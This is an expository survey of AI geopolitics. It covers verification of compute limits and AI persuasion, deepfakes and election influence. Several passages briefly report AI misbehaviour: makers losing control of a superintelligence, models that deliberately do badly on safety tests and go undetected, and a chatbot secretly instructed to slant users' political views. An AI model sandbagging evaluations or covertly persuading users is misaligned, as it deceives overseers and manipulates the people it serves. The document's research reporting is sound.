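Katzke and Futerman propose that states agree not to develop superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the main reason people give for racing. In that case, they argue, rivals would have good reason to attack before that state succeeded. An AI able to defeat the strongest armed forces would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to create such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's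 courts and legislature, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraining alone 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/9. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. The other rows show what happens if one of their payoffs changes.

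| Payoffs | Restraint is worth | Racing is worth | Restraint pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's | 10*p* | 1 + *p* | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9, not 2 | 10*p* | 1 + 8*p* | 50% |
| Restraining alone is worth −50, not 0 | 60*p* − 50 | 1 + *p* | 86% |

How much trust a state needs before it holds back depends on how much worse it is to lose a race than to take part in one. If a race would probably end in disaster for everyone, the difference is small and a little trust is enough. A government that is confident it can control its own AI will see a large difference and demand much more trust. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, so it chooses to build.

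They also think that a ban on superintelligence could escape the "dead zone" in which Vaynman and Volpe place AI. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can detect, and an economy cannot depend on a system that does not yet exist. The first reason is weaker, because companies also build enormous data centres for commercial models. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets, but a government that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermarks.

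Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has fully begun. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. If American leaders keep saying the two countries are racing, China may feel compelled to start. They also warn that a ban would get harder to enforce as better methods reduced the hardware needed.

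Joint research on AI safety may be more promising, and so may sharing safety methods without an agreement. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect, since a method that makes an AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army. Still, sharing research is one of the few steps a state can take alone without falling far behind.

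### Proof that a leader would hold back

If one state is likely to lead whatever happens, it can still try to reduce the third estimate, the chance that it would abuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. They present reassurance as self-interest, since fighting China would be far worse for the United States than reassuring it.

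They identify two main difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may no longer deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the people who hold it. Suppose a rival puts the chance of abuse at 2% under the current American government, but sees a 25% chance that a government with a 30% chance of abuse will replace it. The overall chance is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30%, or 9%. This exceeds the alarmed rival's limit of 7%, even though the rival trusts the current government.

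Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on the state's later actions.

| Signal | Example | When the state pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Later, and only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk cost | Money spent on making AI models respect sovereignty | Now, whatever it does later |
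| Instalment cost | A binding commitment to keep funding that work | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible cost | A deposit held by a third party | Now, but it gets the deposit back if it keeps its promise |

If abusing a decisive advantage were worth 100 more than restraint to an aggressive state, a sunk or instalment cost of 30 would not change that difference, because the state loses the money either way. The state would gladly pay it to avoid a preventive attack and dominate later. A deposit of 30 that the state forfeits if it abuses its advantage would reduce the gain to 70, but only a penalty above 100 would deter it.

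A large enough penalty would deter even an aggressive state, so it would work without revealing whether the state was peaceful. But a state with a decisive advantage might not care about its reputation, and a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its intended victim at the same time.

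A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of abuse altogether, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. Developers could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuses to use them. Engineers could also design weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Each idea runs into serious trouble:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse.
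- A harmless-looking AI could still invent technologies that others turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits.
- A rival would have to believe that no secret AI or unrestricted weapons existed elsewhere.
- A weapon that fires only in self-defence has to recognise an attack, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to deceive it.

Patell and Guest also discuss automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm that shut down a country's defences would do far more damage than one that restored sanctions. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

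Their more practical proposals include giving Congress a larger role before any first strike or covert action, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. Some of these steps could backfire. For instance, a new rule on AI-designed weapons might lead other states to think the United States was about to have them.

Each of these measures is weak alone. Together they might satisfy a doubtful rival, which needs only to believe that abuse is less likely than not, but they probably would not satisfy an alarmed one. Reassurance is therefore easiest before rivals become convinced that superintelligence is near.

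### How could anyone check?

Most of these plans require states to know something about each other's AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: keeping known data centres within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden data centres would be the first of the three to become impossible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

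New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An agreement would also have to cover China's own factories. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each factory and compare the total with the number they find in data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

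Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI searched only for large data centres, and those it found held 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so hidden data centres could exist.

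Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips could do as much computing in two months as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate. A hidden site of this size could not match the largest projects, but it becomes more dangerous every year as methods improve.

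| Method | What exists | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records and some tracking, but no international register | Who has how much computing power, and where |
| Satellite images | Already in use for large sites | Little that a rival cannot already see |
| Inspectors and video tours | Usable now, but no AI treaty relies on them | A site's layout, equipment and security |
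| Rerunning parts of a training run | Research proposals | Training data and methods |
| Chips that enforce rules | Some components | Little if secure, but a great deal if they contain a backdoor |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and is not continuous. Inspectors can count machines but cannot see what they are computing. To let inspectors check that, a developer could save copies of its model throughout training, and the inspectors could rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the record, rerunning 50 stretches would have a 92% chance of revealing it. But inspectors would need the developer's data and code, so they would have to do the work on computers that both sides trusted not to leak.

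A less intrusive idea is to monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on this link because monitoring it covers a whole cluster of machines without fitting a monitor to every chip.

The most ambitious proposal is to build verification into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that all the chip's data must pass through. This processor could certify that a training run had stayed below an agreed computing limit without revealing exactly how much it used. It could also block a larger run unless several governments approved. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip. Such chips might also let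 a rival run the leader's best model in private without being able to copy it, which would reduce the leader's advantage.

Some of the components exist. Nvidia's chips can encrypt their work and provide some proof of what they are running, and engineers have published open designs for security processors. Nobody has built a complete system that could withstand a determined government, and the people designing one thought in 2025 that it might take several years. They also have no reliable way to detect a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test.

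China has been suspicious of Nvidia's chips, so it would hardly accept an American-designed processor that could switch off its data centres. One solution in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is to put two processors in each case, one from each side, and lock the device if they disagree. Inspectors would also take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 chips were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but if only 100 were, the chance would fall to about 10%. Inspections would therefore be more likely to expose the secret training of a large model, which would take many compromised chips, than the theft of a model, which might take a single device.

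Even a successful check can make a state less secure, because disclosing a data centre's location to inspectors also helps saboteurs. This trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest for a state that fears preventive attack. A chip count also does not show whether a government would abuse its power.

Any agreement in the next few years would have to rely at first on human inspectors and cameras, because millions of chips without the new hardware are already in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing such methods on American chip exports first, including video tours in which an auditor directs the camera. China would see those tests as part of an effort to deny it chips. It would have more reason to join a trial that also let Chinese inspectors direct a camera around an American data centre.

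## AI-generated content and public trust

A video tour of a data centre can reassure a rival only if the rival believes the video. Voters similarly can't be sure that recordings of politicians are real, because anyone can now make realistic images, voices and videos with AI. In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that added visible watermarks to its output, and within about a week other websites were offering to remove the watermarks. Companies have also released chatbots that can argue for almost any political position.

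Generative AI tools could affect social stability, which here means how far people trust institutions, whether they accept election results, and how much unrest there is. Researchers can measure all three. Low trust alone is weak evidence of an effect from AI. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who trusted the federal government at least most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 20% in the spring of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

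### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Conversations of about nine minutes moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. A month after people talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

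The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 30% of the claims from the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. However, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

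AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters they had coached.

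Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chat with an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. This matters for unrest, which depends heavily on whether people who are already angry decide to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, unlike joining a banned protest.

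### Why do the effects shrink in ordinary use?

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

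| | One open conversation | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 21 points | 1 point |
| Users who came across the topic | All, by design | 60% |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 212 words | 54 words |

The hidden persuasion had few chances to work, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers added features that encouraged users to talk about economics. But this explains only part of why it had less effect than the open conversation. The secret instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A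 passing remark in a chat about something else probably persuades much less than a sustained argument.

Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the bias by asking the same questions regularly and comparing the answers.

Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade. Even a small effect could decide a very close election. In a hypothetical election where 30% of voters use a chatbot and it moves 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.6 points.

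### Do politicians gain by calling real recordings fake?

Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worry that voters will fall for fakes and also start to doubt what is real. A politician caught on camera could then escape blame by calling the recording a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

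Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno tested the idea on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal. They then read an invented claim of misinformation, apology or simple denial from the politician, or no response at all, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Williamson reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that false claims of "fake news" preserved more support than apologising or staying silent. These claims worked across party lines, but mostly failed when participants had seen a video.

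Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that a politician could benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Their 182 participants in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Those who then read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. But an apology confirms the offence, and the experiment had no group that read nothing. Taken with the American results, this suggests that falsely claiming a deepfake works better for a politician than apologising, but may work no better than staying silent. Neither team found that such lies lowered general trust in the media.

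### What happened in the 2026 midterms?

The US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were a much larger test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). One AI-generated ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at a card that read "Death to America" (Xinhua, 2026, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

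The Republicans lost control of both chambers, and James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads did not sway voters. The result alone cannot prove this, because campaigns attack their strongest opponents most and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. But the conclusion fits earlier experiments in which political advertising of any kind had small effects.

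*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also reports that chatbots generally answered practical questions about voting accurately 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. In late September, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

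There was little sign of unrest. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts spreading rumours that power cuts and voting machine faults were deliberate. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the voting machines, but this did not lead to protests. The timing suggests that a leader's words can do more than AI fakes to calm or inflame a dispute, especially since the rumours drew on real faults and vote counts. However, the rumours might have faded anyway, and a closer result would have been a harder test of a leader's influence.

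### A Russian operation in Germany

Foreign governments also use AI to influence voters. During the 2024 US election, the major foreign operations still relied on human actors, according to Poynter (2024). In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Nobody has published a measure of the stories' effect.

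Storm-1516, a Russian network, targeted Germany's February 2025 election. That January, the newsroom Correctiv and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified about 100 German-language websites that posed as news outlets and carried AI-written articles. The network published false stories on such sites, including videos in which invented witnesses accused politicians of crimes, and sympathetic accounts then spread them on social media. Just before the vote, fake videos appeared to show someone in Hamburg shredding postal votes for the far-right party AfD, and Leipzig ballot papers that omitted the party.

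AI mainly made the material easier to produce. Researchers at Clemson University and elsewhere studied an earlier English-language site linked to the same network. After its operators began using AI to rewrite articles in 2023, they published more stories on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

Some of the network's videos drew many views, but views do not measure belief. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote, about what polls had predicted, and turnout was the highest since German reunification. No published study has found that the operation changed votes. The best comparable evidence comes from Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to it, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes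 or voting.

German officials called the ballot videos fake before election day. In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over the Storm-1516 operation and a cyberattack on air traffic control. Days later, the European Union imposed sanctions on 12 people, including John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom it linked to networks of fake news sites. Russia denied involvement. Because Germany named Storm-1516 in its complaint, the link between the operation and Germany's response is unusually clear. The operation may have changed very few votes, but it gave Germany a reason to see Russia as hostile.

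### How could distrust at home affect diplomacy?

A leader's public promise to another country is more believable if voters would punish the leader for breaking it, which makes the promise a kind of costly signal. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz described a foreign crisis to 1,127 Americans. Disapproval was 16 points higher when the president threatened to use force and then backed down than when the president stayed out from the start. If half of voters wrongly believed that the president had kept the promise, or that the other country had broken its word first, the penalty might fall to about 8 points. A foreign government would then have less reason to rely on the promise.

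Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, expect false information to hurt democracies most, because their promises depend more on voters knowing what their leaders have done. They cite research in which governments reduced the backlash against breaking international rules by inventing a convincing excuse. There is experimental evidence that voters punish broken promises and that excuses soften the punishment. It is conjecture that AI fakes will make such excuses more effective, or that foreign governments will trust promises less as a result. Morse and Pratt acknowledge that scholars know much less about false information's effects on foreign policy than about its effects on public opinion.

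Morse and Pratt describe how false claims that UN peacekeepers were smuggling weapons or helping terrorists damaged missions in Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A government can also use a fake as an excuse to do what it already wants. In May 2017 hackers put false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Qatar said within hours that they were fake, but less than two weeks later Saudi Arabia and three other countries cut off relations. The four countries had quarrelled with Qatar for years and kept up their boycott long after the denial, so the fake was probably a pretext.

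False content actually deceives officials less often, but it does happen. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a false story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. In 2025, an impostor used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, though American officials said the attempts failed. No AI fake is publicly known to have caused a military attack.

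The opposite error, dismissing something real, could be just as dangerous. *Liar's dividend*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites a *New York Times* report that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video in March 2026, during the Iran war, while AI was making people doubt what they saw. If a leader needed to calm a crisis with a recorded message, the other side might lose time checking whether it was authentic, so a secure line between governments would help more than a better video.

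### Labels, provenance records and limits on release

Governments and companies have several ways to respond, but there is little evidence about how well most of them work.

| Policy | Evidence of effect | Risk to free expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible labels** | They can make viewers more sceptical, even of real videos | People may dismiss honest or satirical work |
| **Provenance records** | They can show where a file came from, but few viewers see them | They may expose anonymous sources |
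| **Bans on deceptive deepfakes before elections** | Little, and campaigns can publish earlier | Officials may prosecute satire |
| **Limits on what AI tools will make** | They hinder casual users, but people can switch to open models | Companies decide what people may create |
| **Outside audits of chatbots** | They could expose hidden persuasion, but remain largely untried | Low if auditors cannot dictate answers |

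When a foundation run by American political consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, viewers became more distrustful of both, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Labels may have less effect on written arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues told some of 1,601 Americans that AI had written a policy message. Most of them believed this, but the message persuaded them as much as it persuaded the other participants.

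Patchy labelling can also mislead. In a hypothetical case where AI made 10% of political videos and creators labelled 30% of those, an unlabelled video would still have a 7% chance of being AI-made. If they labelled 90%, the chance would fall to about 1%. The absence of a label is therefore informative only when labelling is nearly complete, and dishonest creators have the most reason to leave labels off. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an ad labelled "AI-generated" in type so small that viewers could easily miss it. Detection cannot yet reliably make up for missing labels. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots his team tested failed to identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves.

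A provenance record is a signed note of where a file came from, attached by the camera or AI tool that made it. The record includes a hash of the file's contents, which anyone can recompute to check whether the file has changed. Such a record would make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording, but a screenshot removes it, and people can't tell from a missing record whether a file is genuine. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

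Bans raise harder questions about free speech. Texas made it a crime to try to harm a candidate by distributing deceptive deepfake videos within 30 days of an election. The ban did not apply to a Republican deepfake of Talarico because it appeared in March 2026, outside that period, as IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* (2026) explains. A longer ban would catch more fakes but also more satire, which made up most of the entries in a database of deepfakes from the 2024 election. In 2025 a federal judge struck down California's broader ban for violating free speech.

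Developers can refuse to imitate real people's voices or faces, but limits on persuasive chatbots would be hard to maintain. Hackenburg and colleagues used a small open model that can run on a laptop, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies each time. With this method, the small model was as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company that withheld its best chatbot would therefore do little to stop a determined government from building a persuasive one itself.

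### China's labelling rules

China has gone furthest in making labels compulsory. Since September 2025, companies whose services generate text, images, audio or video have had to add hidden labels to the files, and visible ones where the content could mislead people. Social media platforms must check for hidden labels and mark a post as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if their own systems detect signs of AI. A user can ask for a file without a visible label, but the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also ban people from maliciously removing or forging labels.

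These rules address partial labelling better than America's mix of state laws and company policies. But there is no good public evidence that they have increased trust or reduced unrest. Surveys already reported very high trust in China's government, and people may not criticise it freely to pollsters.

The state security minister's article on Mythos showed that Chinese officials treat AI as a matter of state security. Political control is also part of the stated purpose of China's AI rules. The 2023 regulations on generative AI prohibit content that incites people to undermine national unity or social stability, and they require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment. Records that help the police trace a fraudster's fake video can also help them trace a critic's satire. Morse and Pratt note that the Chinese government has told AI developers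 to follow its line on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, so a chatbot's answer on either subject could be correctly labelled as AI-generated and still mislead the reader.
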